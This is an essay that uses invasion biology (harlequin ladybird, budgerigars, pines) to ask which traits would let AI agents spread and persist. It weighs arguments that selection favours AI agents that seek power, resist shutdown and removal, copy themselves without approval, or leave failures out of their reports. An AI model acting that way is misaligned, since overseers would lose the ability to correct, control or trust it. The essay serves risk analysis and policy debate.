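# Which traits would let AI agents spread and persist: lessons from invasive species

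## What an invasion is, and what it would mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and memory that can take a series of actions towards a goal. People start agents, pay for them and switch them off, mostly on computers that a company manages. Agents may also come to run in an open environment, meaning one, such as the public internet, where no single party decides which agents run, copy themselves or disappear. Suppose many kinds of agent get loose there. Which kinds will still be running and multiplying a few years later, and could anyone have predicted this?

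Invasion biology is the branch of ecology that studies species people have carried to new regions. Its researchers have asked for decades which traits let plants and animals spread and persist there. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of the world's biodiversity, counts more than 37,000 alien species that have established themselves outside their native range, and reports documented harmful effects for more than 3,500 of them.

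### Four stages, and one beetle

Most zoologists used to describe invasions by the stages a species passes through, while most botanists described them by the barriers in its way. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) merged the two approaches into four stages, each with its own barriers. In the transport stage, a species crosses geographic barriers. In the introduction stage, it gets out of captivity or cultivation. To establish, it must survive and reproduce, and to spread, it must disperse into places where the environment still suits it.

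The harlequin ladybird, an Asian beetle that eats aphids, has gone through all four stages. Mountains confined it to its native range until people shipped it abroad to control pests. *Bridgehead Effect in the Worldwide Invasion of the Biocontrol Harlequin Ladybird* (Lombaert, Guillemaud and colleagues, 2010) dates the first releases to 1916 in North America and 1982 in Europe. European growers used it mainly in glasshouses, from which it could escape. Transport and introduction were therefore easy, but establishment was difficult. The North American releases produced no invasive population for some seventy years, until one appeared in Louisiana in 1988.

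Nobody deliberately released the beetle in Britain, but it arrived anyway, and volunteers recorded its spread. Roy and Brown (2015), in *Ten years of invasion*, date the first British record to 2004, though two sightings from 2003 came to light later. The beetles survived that winter and bred in 2005. Between 2004 and 2008 they moved north at about 105 kilometres a year, partly by flying and partly with human help; one reached Scotland in a suitcase. Their spread slowed in Scotland, perhaps because it is both cold and wet. Cold alone is an unlikely reason, since the beetle's native range includes southern Siberia. Camacho-Cervantes, Ortega-Iturriaga and del-Val (2017), in *From effective biocontrol agent to successful invader*, counted established populations in at least 59 countries outside the native range.

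Establishment is the easiest stage to misjudge. Blackburn and colleagues treat it as a property of a population over several generations, because individuals may survive and breed while the population as a whole shrinks. Their example is the budgerigar. On Tresco, in the Isles of Scilly, a free-flying flock lived and bred from 1972 to 1975, apparently only because people gave it food and shelter. Cage birds that escape elsewhere in Britain soon die. In Florida the species spread quite widely, then declined for unknown reasons. One species can thus be at three different points in the scheme, so a statement about how far it has progressed needs a place and a date.

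The stages also matter when looking for causes, because a trait that gets an animal shipped across an ocean may not help it after it arrives. To learn why some species pass a barrier, researchers have to compare them with species that reached the same barrier and failed there.

### The newcomer and the place

A species may succeed because of its own traits or because of the place it reaches. *Quantifying levels of biological invasion* (Catford, Vesk and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes invasiveness, which is how readily a type spreads into new places, from invasibility, which is how open a place is to new types. To measure invasibility, one would release the same species in the same numbers in several places and compare survival. Field data rarely allow this comparison because the number of individuals released (propagule pressure) differs so much between places. For example, a harbour may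 have many alien species because it is easy to invade or because many ships bring them there.

Laboratory experiments can help show how the resident community affects an invader's chances. In *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*, Hu, Barbier and colleagues (2025) built 17 bacterial communities from pools of 20 species each. After six days they added a randomly chosen outside species, and six days later they checked whether it was still there. They repeated this with seven to nine different invaders per community. Invasions succeeded in 8 of 61 attempts where the mix of resident species kept fluctuating, and in 1 of 60 where it had settled down. Because the invaders were chosen at random, the residents probably explain the difference, though the evidence includes only nine successful invasions.

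The two properties are hard to separate completely. *Disentangling the relationships among abundance, invasiveness and invasibility in trait space* presents a model that predicts both from where the newcomer's traits lie relative to those of the residents. The same should apply to software, since an agent that is good at guessing passwords is invasive only where passwords are weak.

### Spread and harm

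*Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* describes two meanings of "invasive". One covers established alien species that spread rapidly over long distances. The other, which the Convention on Biological Diversity supports, covers only alien species that damage the environment, the economy or health. The meaning based on spread is better suited to questions about which types will persist and multiply, because spread is a poor guide to damage.

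In *The invasiveness of an introduced species does not predict its impact* (2007), Ricciardi and Cohen ranked 67 introduced species from 0 to 7 by their worst recorded effect on native species. The top rank went to invaders that had cut the populations of at least two native species by more than 80% in several regions. The ranks had essentially no correlation with average speed of spread (−0.04), and the share of introductions that had taken hold predicted impact no better. Goldfish have spread around the world without doing much ecological damage, while the Asiatic clam in San Francisco Bay has spread little but has had strong effects. The study counted only losses of native species, so invasiveness could still be linked to economic damage or changes to habitats.

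The harlequin ladybird meets both criteria. Roy and Brown report that seven of the eight native ladybird species assessed in Britain became less widespread as the harlequin arrived. This is a correlation, but native ladybird DNA found in the guts of harlequin larvae makes a causal link more plausible.

Spread and harm are probably linked at least as loosely in AI agents as in invasive species. An agent that never copies itself could do serious damage in an afternoon, while a very widespread one might do little except use computing power that someone else pays for.

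### What counts as one agent

Unlike a beetle, which carries everything it needs in one body, an AI agent depends on several separate parts. Its core is the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, stored as a file. Ordinary software feeds the model its instructions, stores its memory and carries out its commands. The agent also needs tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes code, and computing power, which for large models means costly chips. Finally, it needs accounts, with the passwords and access keys to use them, and some means of payment. Masumori (2026) observes in *OpenLife* that agents now routinely have access to filesystems, online services and code execution, and increasingly to payment systems.

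These parts can belong to different people. Many agents run on a model whose weights never leave the developer's servers, so an agent may copy its software and memory to a new machine and still depend on the developer for the model. Counting copies of an agent's files would therefore be a misleading way to count agents.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), which presents a mathematical model of how populations of agents grow, offers a better rule. It counts an active system, complete with model, memory, tools and computing power, as one unit. Copying weights or taking over a server adds to the population only if it leads to another active system that can itself help to add more, so a million downloads of a model would not by themselves increase the population. A controller and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one.

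Their rule also counts additions that don't resemble the system that brought them about. That is too broad for questions about inherited traits, so the table uses "copy" only for additions that carry something over from that system.

| Ecology | The harlequin ladybird | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | One beetle | One active agent that can help to add more |
| Copy | One offspring | A new active agent with the weights, instructions or memory of an earlier one |
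| Loss | A death | An agent stops for good, because its money or computing power runs out, its access ends, or someone shuts it down |
| Transport | Shipment out of Asia | The agent's parts reach computers outside its developer's control, through sale, download or theft |
| Introduction (release) | Escape from a glasshouse, or release in a field | The agent starts running in an open environment, by someone's choice or by escape |
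| Establishment | Wintering and breeding in Britain | Additions keep pace with losses over many rounds of copying, with no further releases by people |
| Spread | 105 km a year northwards | The population takes hold on other networks, providers and kinds of machine |

Captivity has close counterparts for AI agents. An agent in a sealed test environment is like an organism in quarantine. An agent working in a customer's office is more like a garden plant, since little prevents it from escaping.

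Copying alone doesn't show that a population is established. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes file-sharing servers, with no AI model in them, that rent further servers with Bitcoin and install copies of themselves. In one simulated run, the fleet had starting money but no income. It copied itself as programmed, spent the money and expired on schedule. In another, the simulation gave the fleet an income set above its total rent. The copying worked in both runs, but neither tested whether such a fleet could earn enough to pay its rent. The budgerigars of Tresco likewise bred without showing that they could support themselves.

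The point at which spread begins is partly a matter of convention. *The spread of non‐native species* finds no widely accepted threshold even for animals and plants. Physical distance matters little for software, so the better measure for AI agents is probably how much the new hosts differ from the original. This fits the ecological scheme, in which a spreading population has to establish itself repeatedly in increasingly unfamiliar conditions.

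### Sorting and selection

The types of agent that remain after some years may differ from those people released, even if no type has changed. Ecologists see this kind of sorting in species carried by ships. A ship pumps harbour water into its ballast tanks, along with whatever lives in it. Only some of the harbour's species enter the tanks, some of those survive the voyage, fewer survive release, and fewer still go on to breed where they are released. The species that do are an unusual sample of those in the original harbour.

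Selection changes the population itself over generations, through inherited differences in fitness, which here means the expected rate at which a type adds copies minus the rate at which it loses them. In the harlequin ladybird's native range, for example, the young of closely related parents do worse than others, because harmful mutations that usually stay hidden take effect when both parents pass them on. *Investigating the genetic load of an emblematic invasive species* reports that in the invasive populations, inbred young are as fit as others. *Increase in Male Reproductive Success and Female Reproductive Investment in Invasive Populations* explains that selection probably purged the mutations during the invasion, because beetles in which they took effect left fewer descendants.

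Selection may also explain the beetle's sudden success after seventy years, but this is less certain. Lombaert and colleagues used genetic markers to trace the invasions of South America, Africa and (in large part) Europe back to the one population in eastern North America. They infer that some evolutionary change happened there, since one change is a simpler explanation than several independent ones, but they did not identify it. *The evolutionary dynamics of biological invasions* adds that the North American invaders descend from both eastern and western Asian stock, so a lucky mixture of the two may have contributed.

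Sorting alone can make hard-to-remove AI agents predominate. If operators shut down every agent they can find, the remaining ones will be those that are hard to find, even if no agent has ever copied itself. The claim that agents will grow harder to remove over time is stronger because it requires selection. Copies must differ from one another, those differences must pass to further copies, and there must be enough rounds of copying for the differences to add up. The argument that selection will favour power-seeking agents, those that acquire resources, access or influence beyond what the present task needs, also requires these conditions.

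### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike ladybirds, agents can make exact copies of themselves. A lone male ladybird can't start a population, but a single agent can, because it needs no mate and runs no risk of inbreeding. But exact copying also removes the variation that selection works on, at least until the copies pick up different memories or someone edits their instructions. It also gives every copy the same weaknesses, so a defence that stops one may stop them all.

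People also redesign agents on purpose. Breeders do this with animals, but they have to work with the variation they find or can induce, and the changes don't always help the animal in the wild. *Population-specific expression of antimicrobial peptides conferring pathogen resistance in the invasive ladybird* mentions that mass rearing of a European strain favoured mutations that are uncommon in both native and invasive beetles. A developer, by contrast, can give an agent a new ability in a single update, and an agent with access to its own software may be able to do the same. The record of an older version is then a weak guide to its successor, which is why Crawley and Tanaka want developers to repeat their population estimates for every new generation of models.

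According to Crawley and Tanaka, agents can add to their population by winning over AI systems that are already running. This kind of recruitment has no good parallel among beetles, since a harlequin ladybird can eat a native ladybird but cannot turn it into a harlequin. With recruitment, the spread of a behaviour may be separate from the spread of a type of agent.

The last difference is that a company can sometimes shut down AI agents after they have spread, whereas there is no effective way to control the harlequin ladybird, let alone remove it. A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can cut off every agent that depends on them, wherever the rest of the agent's software runs. It loses this power once the weights are public. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report on models that anyone may download, concludes that nobody can contain such a model after release,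 and that others can modify it to get around its safeguards. Stopping an agent built on such a model requires finding every running copy or cutting off the machines and money it depends on.

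## The argument that selection will favour power-seeking and resilience

Several researchers expect natural selection to make AI agents power-seeking and resilient. Resilience is the ability of an agent or a population to survive removal attempts and changed conditions, or to recover from them. Their reasoning has five premises:

1. AI systems differ from one another.
2. Copies inherit those differences.
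3. Some of the differences affect how many copies persist.
4. People do not control which systems multiply.
5. In that setting, power-seeking and resilience raise fitness.

If all five premises are true, power-seeking and resilient agents should become common. Premises 1 to 3 are the conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970 for natural selection to happen. They do not determine which traits it will favour, and most of the dispute so far has been about premise 4.

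### Competition as the selector

Hendrycks gives the best-known version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expects companies and armed forces to do the selecting. Each adopts the agents that get the most done, because its rivals will if it does not. Checking an agent's work costs money and seems pointless after months without an error, so people check less. They also give agents broader tasks, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

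Hendrycks argues that these conditions can favour agents with looser limits. An agent told only not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told to obey it, so it will sometimes earn more, and its owner will then run more copies of it. Selection can also favour self-preservation without the agent intending to preserve itself, he argues, because operators readily switch off an agent they can do without but hesitate over one they have built into their daily operations. A more powerful agent, with more money and influence, usually serves its owner's goals better, which gives the owner a reason to keep it.

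People do most of the copying in this scenario, at least at first, so premise 4 looks false. Hendrycks replies that their control is largely nominal, because managers who would otherwise lose their market must deploy the most competitive agent, whatever they would prefer. He therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, and says that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

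His historical evidence is that developers have traded safety properties for performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, was much stronger and much harder to understand. Large language models then had abilities their makers had not anticipated. This is decent evidence that developers will accept opacity in exchange for capability, but weaker evidence that they will accept power-seeking, which customers would probably mind much more.

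Hendrycks also uses "selfish" broadly, to cover any behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. An AI that takes over someone's job can therefore count as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to interpret. A reader could accept that AIs selfish in this sense will predominate and still doubt that they will seek power.

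### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels do separate the two kinds of selection in their April 2026 paper on "evolvable AI" in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves evolve. In the paper's breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In its ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Premise 4 holds only in the ecosystem scenario, and the researchers fear that AI development will slide into it from the breeder scenario.

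Part of their evidence for what happens in an ecosystem comes from Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how self-replicating programs in Tierra competed for memory and processor time, though Ray set them no goals. Parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. The hosts evolved resistance, and then parasites of the parasites appeared. Cooperative programs also evolved, but cheats then invaded them.

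A later system, Avida, kept its programs in separate, protected areas of memory and rewarded them for performing logic tasks. It also produced conflict and growing complexity. But as *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) points out, Avida's designers chose the rewards. Avida therefore lies somewhere between the two scenarios, and Tierra is the better evidence about ecosystems. Tierra shows that cheating can evolve among programs with little or no intelligence. It shows less about how easily an AI agent could start such a process, because Ray's programs could already copy themselves and had an environment to do it in.

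Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also do not think harm requires much intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives their example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. It adds that AI systems and people use the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator would eventually divert some that people need. The April paper cautioned, however, that known agents could not fully replicate themselves, that people still provide the maintenance AI systems depend on, and that the breeder scenario is less likely to end in catastrophe.

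### Variation, inheritance and fitness

Hendrycks supports the first three premises with the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one round of copying to the next:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × d) / W

Here z is the value of the trait in one agent, w is the number of agents it leaves in the next round (counting itself if it is still running), and d is the average value of the trait among those agents minus z. W is the average of w. Cov is covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, and E is an average over the population.

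Suppose that 50 out of 100 agents are hard to remove. A month later, these have left an average of 1.2 agents each, and the others 0.8. There are still 100 agents, but 60 are now hard to remove. The first term of the equation is this increase in their share, 0.1. Now suppose that copying is unreliable, and one in six of the agents left by the hard-to-remove ones has lost the trait. The second term is then −0.1, so the share stays at 0.5.

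The formula applies to anything that leaves successors, so Hendrycks can use it for software. But that generality also means it can't settle whether his conclusion is right. The covariance is the same whether an open network or a purchasing department causes it, and it can be negative. If people delete power-seeking agents and order more copies of docile ones, all of Lewontin's conditions hold, but power-seeking becomes rarer.

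Premise 1, that AI systems differ, is plainly true. How much they differ also matters, because the rate of adaptation is proportional to the variation available, according to a theorem by the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher that Hendrycks cites. Agents that run on the same few models share most of what makes them work, and differ mainly in their instructions, memory and tools. Selection among these agents could quickly change their instructions, memory and tools while leaving the model weights unchanged.

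The source of new variation in AI is less clear. In living things, it comes from errors in copying DNA, although the cells of plants, animals and fungi repair most of these errors and generally leave at most about one per ten billion base pairs copied. Agents can copy themselves exactly, so most useful variation in AI will have to come from someone or something that edits the system.

Inheritance is nearly perfect when an agent copies its own files. It is looser between model generations, because developers retrain the model and may remove a trait on purpose. Hendrycks still counts this as inheritance, since developers reuse designs, training data and training environments, and the Price equation requires only some resemblance. That is correct, but when the resemblance is weak, the second term of the equation can easily outweigh the first.

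AI systems also acquire traits from systems that are not their ancestors. Developers borrow from competitors, merge models, and attach small add-on files that change how a model behaves. An agent might also work out which ability it needs to survive and then look for code that supplies it. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria taking up resistance genes from quite different lineages. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think it could let AI evolve faster than living things. Their critics, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, think that natural selection becomes less effective when lines of descent mix this much.

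Müller and his colleagues seem to have the stronger argument, at least about danger, because resistance genes spread across bacterial lineages and cause great trouble however tangled the family tree is. But the type of bacterium that first carried a resistance gene may gain nothing when the trait spreads to others. The same would be true if AI systems borrowed traits from one another, and it would then be easier to predict which traits become common than which agents do.

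Premise 3, that some differences affect how many copies persist, is also true, although success often has little to do with the product. Hendrycks mentions Internet Explorer, which people used for years partly because some websites required it and Microsoft prevented them from removing it, though it eventually lost to better browsers. An agent could likewise become common because a large company ships it with its other products. Counting copies is therefore a misleading way to judge which traits helped. Hendrycks's more careful statement of the conditions, in an appendix, does require that the trait itself cause part of the difference in how many copies persist.

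### Domesticated and feral

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that much follows from this. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, pups take after their parents, and some dogs leave more pups than others. Yet people have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and have often killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated while people control its breeding and feral once it regains that control. By this standard, house cats are at best partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates.

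By the same standard, today's AI systems are domesticated. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI's staff decided what to build, test and release, not because GPT-4 made slightly different copies of itself and competed with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks reaches his alarming conclusion by switching between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI meets the minimal conditions for selection, which breeding also meets, and then predicts the traits that come from selection without a breeder.

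They describe this using a scheme by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian, depending on factors such as how faithfully traits pass to offspring, whether small changes in a trait make small changes in fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, since they multiply but do not mutate. AI development is also far from the typical case. Its lines of descent are tangled, and its designers make large changes at once. Above all, people who can foresee some of the consequences choose both the changes and which variants succeed. Such a population still evolves, but the way wild animals have evolved is a poor guide to what it will become.

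As Boudry and Friederich themselves stress, "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Breeders may also get traits they didn't select for. Potato breeders, who did not know how inheritance worked at the molecular level, sometimes produced poisonous plants.

Hendrycks could still answer that competition leaves the breeder no choice. Boudry and Friederich therefore look at aviation and nuclear power, two dangerous technologies that became safer in competitive industries. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and legal settlements after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators can't list its possible failures in advance, and that engineers understand much less of how it works.

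A third difference, which seems more important, is that an AI agent can harm people other than its owner. Airline passengers care about safety because they are on the plane, but the owner of an agent that cheats other people may be content with it and may buy more. Nuclear accidents also harm outsiders, and it took regulation and liability to make nuclear safety profitable. The aviation and nuclear cases show that competition can favour safe products when buyers or the law penalise dangerous ones. This condition holds in some markets for AI agents and probably not in others.

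Breeders can also select only on what they see. Hendrycks notes that appearing useful spreads an AI about as well as being useful. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent that hides its true aims to survive selection must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair point about scheming agents, but an agent can benefit from a careless judge without having any aims. If customers keep the agents that report success, agents that leave out their failures will do better than agents that mention them, even if nobody planned it. Boudry and Friederich would presumably say that developers will notice and correct this, and sometimes they will.

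Premise 4 is therefore mostly false at present. Companies and their customers decide which AI systems multiply, and Hendrycks's claim that competition leaves them no real choice is too strong.

### The exchange over who does the selecting

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered this criticism in their April paper. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, by Boudry, quotes their answers at length and responds to each. The three researchers object that the comparison with breeding presumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors then decide which versions survive. A company may select for docility, but a platform that later uses the model may select for engagement, and a criminal may select for skill at attacking computers. The three researchers think this resembles an ecology more than breeding.

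Boudry replies that selection by thousands of separate people is still breeding. Medieval farmers produced their crop varieties without any central programme, and dog breeders have produced many different kinds of dog. He argues that because people want different things, one kind of AI is less likely to dominate. Even a harmful agent bred by a criminal is shaped by the criminal's purposes.

This works for traits on which users disagree, but less well for traits that nearly all of them like. People who want different things from an agent may all prefer one that keeps going when something blocks its way, and thousands of independent choices would then favour the same trait. Persistence of this kind could be a step towards resilience against removal.

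The April paper also objects that developers select AI for cognitive ability, when people can control their creations because they are more intelligent than them. Farmers bred animals and plants for traits such as milk yield or cob size, which did not make a cow or a maize plant harder to control. Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer, which has become far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to switch off. He says that greater ability does not bring a wish to dominate.

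But a chess program can only make chess moves. An agent with access to files, accounts and code could use extra ability against the controls meant to restrain it, if it had a reason to. Boudry is right that ability does not supply a motive, but Müller and his colleagues mainly claim that greater ability makes control easier to lose, and the chess example doesn't refute that.

Boudry also disagrees with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry about how to classify the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system from 2025 that improves its own code. It picks a coding agent from an archive and has a language model write a modified version. It then tests the new version on benchmarks, chiefly SWE-bench, which involves fixing software bugs, and Polyglot, a set of coding challenges. Agents that score well become the basis for further versions. Because better coders are also better at rewriting themselves,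 each improvement can lead to more. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see such techniques as moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the benchmarks, so people still determine which agents reproduce.

Boudry is right about control, and the system is a breeding programme. What's new is that the agents now supply the variation, as engineers used to. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* notes that experiments with evolving robots can't model how replicators arose, because researchers design the replicator by hand. The same limit applies to the Darwin Gödel Machine, so it reveals little about how an agent might begin to multiply without permission.

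PNAS then published a condensed version of Boudry's case together with a response dated 2 July, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026). Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that as AI systems grow more complex, breeders will have to judge them by their behaviour, and that such tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They add that useful systems tend to be less controllable, and that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. They also note that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments. They acknowledge that this is not yet a consequence of evolution, but say it makes a shift to the ecosystem scenario possible. Because the stakes are so high, they want regulators to act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

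In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that developers will have to judge AI by its behaviour and that this carries some risk, but says that breeders of plants and animals always worked this way. This comparison answers the charge that opacity makes selection blind, but not the worry about rare failures, because one bad-tempered dog can't do very much damage. Boudry also rejects the appeal to precaution, arguing that delay also does harm, and cites opposition to nuclear power and to genetically modified rice. This part of the exchange is about policy and leaves open how close the ecosystem scenario is.

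Neither side gives a way to measure that. Rana and Singh (2026) make this complaint in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter to PNAS, published eight days after the reply. They find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful, but think regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds, and they want assessments to cover the whole system around a model. One could measure, for example, what share of new agents start without anyone's approval, and how many of those start others.

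### Agreement about feral agents

Both sides accept that agents which reproduced and competed without human control would be dangerous. Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich expect many generations of such competition to produce agents that strive for dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and thinks it plausible that some will eventually get loose, by accident or through malice. He disagrees with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry about how soon this might happen and how bad it would be. He expects a long arms race, like the one against computer viruses, while they fear that AI might replace or dominate humans.

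Boudry and Friederich question whether feral agents would evolve blindly. Intelligent agents might plan their own development, choosing what to keep and discard much as a breeder would. A single agent that controlled all the others could do this. If many agents compete and none is in charge, each can plan for its own copies, but none decides which copies survive overall. Such agents would be in the same position as companies in Hendrycks's account, but with more freedom to redesign themselves and probably fewer laws to restrain them.

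Feral agents would also start out with whatever traits their breeders had given them. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay gives the example of feral dogs, which may be more aggressive than pets but still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. An agent bred for obedience might similarly stay fairly obedient for some time after it escaped. How long would depend on the number of rounds of copying and on how much obedience hindered its survival and copying.

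### Power-seeking without selection

An older argument for expecting AI to seek power does not involve evolution. An AI that plans well should try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both are useful for almost any goal. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made a version of this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea, which is called instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, illustrates it with a machine that can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off.

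Instrumental convergence could apply to a single agent on its first day if it has a goal and can plan, whereas selection needs a population and many rounds of copying but no planning, as the rabies virus and the parasites of Tierra show. The two arguments can also lead to different predictions. If power-seeking agents attract attention and people remove them, selection will make them rarer, but each newly built agent will still have an instrumental reason to seek power, perhaps more discreetly. Hendrycks therefore prefers the term "fitness convergence". He doubts that an AI obsessed with making paperclips, a stock example in the older literature, would do well among competitors without such an obsession.

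Boudry has recently criticised instrumental convergence for conflating two meanings of "goal". He argues that an evolved creature's goals are lasting drives that hold in all circumstances and belong to a self it is built to preserve, whereas a program's goals are narrow, context-dependent targets that involve no self. An AI system that nobody gives a task will wait indefinitely. He also cites the researcher Eric Drexler's point that a single AI "system" may consist of dozens of specialised models, each started for a brief task, with no lasting entity to have drives. Séb Krier of Google similarly objects that Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, assumes that capable AI must be a unified agent with drives of its own.

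The group replied that developers in the leading laboratories also talk about their models' motivations, because this helps them predict what the models will do. It added that its scenario contains many AIs with many different goals. Boudry thinks this second reply misses Krier's point, which is about whether any single system is unified enough to count as an agent, and he seems right. The reply about prediction is better. Instrumental convergence doesn't require a drive in Boudry's sense. If a system reliably picks steps that bring its task closer to completion, those steps will sometimes include getting money, gaining access and staying switched on, even if the system doesn't care what happens to it afterwards.

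This argument supports power-seeking that lasts as long as the task. Boudry's criticism is strong against the further claim that an agent will want power permanently and for its own sake. An agent that stops when its task is done may not leave any copies behind. But if agents already seek power to complete their tasks, selection could act on that tendency and make it last longer than any one task.

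### What premise 5 claims

Selection would favour power-seeking only if seeking power helped agents persist and multiply, which is premise 5. Hendrycks himself doubts that this premise always holds. An agent that hoards resources may do worse than one that uses them to make more agents. He notes that elephants have evolved to be much smaller and less powerful in places without predators, and that an animal may sacrifice itself for its relatives and still spread its genes. The parasites in Tierra succeeded by skipping resource-intensive steps that their hosts performed.

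The argument is stronger for resilience, because an agent that survives removal attempts loses fewer copies, other things being equal. But hiding, keeping backups and moving between machines all take time and computing power that the agent could have used to copy itself. A type that is easy to remove may still become common if it multiplies fast enough.

According to Premise 5, newcomers with two particular traits will do better in places that nobody manages. No population of feral AI agents exists on which to test this over many generations. But ecologists have spent decades testing predictions of this kind on introduced plants and animals, with records of the species that failed as well as those that spread.

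## Which traits set invasive species apart

The botanist Herbert Baker made the best-known prediction of this kind in the 1960s and 1970s, when he listed the traits of an "ideal weed". Its seeds would germinate in many environments and survive for years in the soil. It would grow quickly, then produce seed for as long as conditions allowed. It could fertilise itself, but wind or unspecialised insects could also pollinate it. Its seeds would travel both short and long distances, and it would regrow from fragments. It would also compete in some special way, such as by smothering its neighbours or poisoning the soil around them.

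Baker thought probably no existing plant had all of these traits. One reason is that some of them draw on the same limited resources. A plant that puts energy into making poisons has less for growth. With the same resources, it can make many small seeds, which travel well, or a few large ones, which give each seedling more food. Other traits support each other. For example, a plant needs fast growth to keep producing seed.

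The list came from looking at successful weeds, and a trait common among them may be just as common among plants that never spread. To find out, researchers have to compare the two groups. By around 1990, some ecologists doubted that such comparisons would find any trait more common in invasive species, and thought every invasion had its own causes.

### A score for pines

Pines are a good test case because people have planted most of the 111 or so species outside their natural ranges, often in large plantations, and have kept good records of what happened (Richardson 2006, *Pinus*). A pine species that has grown abroad for a century without spreading probably didn't lack the opportunity.

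In 1996 Richardson and Marcel Rejmánek chose 24 species, half of them invasive and half not, that people had planted about equally widely for at least a century. They collected data on many biological features of each. They then used discriminant analysis, a statistical method that looks for the weighted sum of measurements that best separates two known groups. The most reliable formula needed only three traits:

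Z = 19.77 − 0.51√M − 3.14√J − 1.21S

M is the average mass of a seed in milligrams, J is the shortest time in years from germination to reproductive maturity, and S is the average number of years between large seed crops. A score above zero suggests that a species is invasive. Since the formula subtracts all three terms, pines score highest if they have light seeds, mature early and produce large crops often.

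Lodgepole pine, from western North America, has seeds of about 4 milligrams, can produce cones at about 5 years old, and has a large seed crop roughly every two years. These round figures give it a score of 19.77 − 1.02 − 7.02 − 2.42, or about 9.3. Richardson lists the species as invasive in six regions, including New Zealand, Chile and Sweden. Sugar pine, also North American, has seeds of about 200 milligrams, first produces cones at about 40 years old, and has a large seed crop about every four years. Its score is about −12, and it is not among the 30 pines that Richardson lists as naturalized (reproducing regularly in the wild outside their native range). Time to maturity accounts for about 13 points of the 21-point difference between their scores, and seed mass for about 6.

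Richardson reports that the formula also separates invasive from non-invasive species beyond the original 24 pines, among other conifers and even broadleaved trees and shrubs. He calls it one of the most robust predictive frameworks in the study of plant invasions. But half of the original pines were invasive, whereas *Conifers as invasive aliens* (2007) counts only 36 invasive conifers worldwide, or 6% of conifer species. A high-scoring conifer picked at random is therefore less likely to be invasive than a high-scoring pine from the original 24.

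The formula works best for trees that rely on wind to spread their seeds, and it has exceptions. The stone pine's seeds are so heavy that no realistic values for the other two traits could bring its score above zero. Yet Richardson lists it as invasive in South Africa, where introduced grey squirrels spread its seeds.

That may be why pines were such a good choice. Wind carries their pollen and, in most species, their seeds. Their roots need certain soil fungi that many parts of the southern hemisphere used to lack, but people have since largely removed that obstacle. Most other plants depend more on animals or other partners, which may be missing in a new region. Richardson suggests that pines therefore show how much a plant's own traits matter when little else holds it back. AI agents are more like the plants that need partners, because many rely on a developer's servers, a payment company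 and somebody's login, so their own traits may be weaker predictors of whether they spread.

A later study of 29 pines helps explain the score. Species with high scores had faster-growing seedlings, more leaf area for a given weight of leaf, and less DNA per cell. The three traits in the formula may therefore be signs that a species generally grows and reproduces quickly. A species' traits can also change. Scimex's *Invasive pines tripled their seed supply to spread across Aotearoa* reports that lodgepole pines in New Zealand have three times as many seeds as those in North America, so measurements from the native range would have underestimated the number of seeds in New Zealand.

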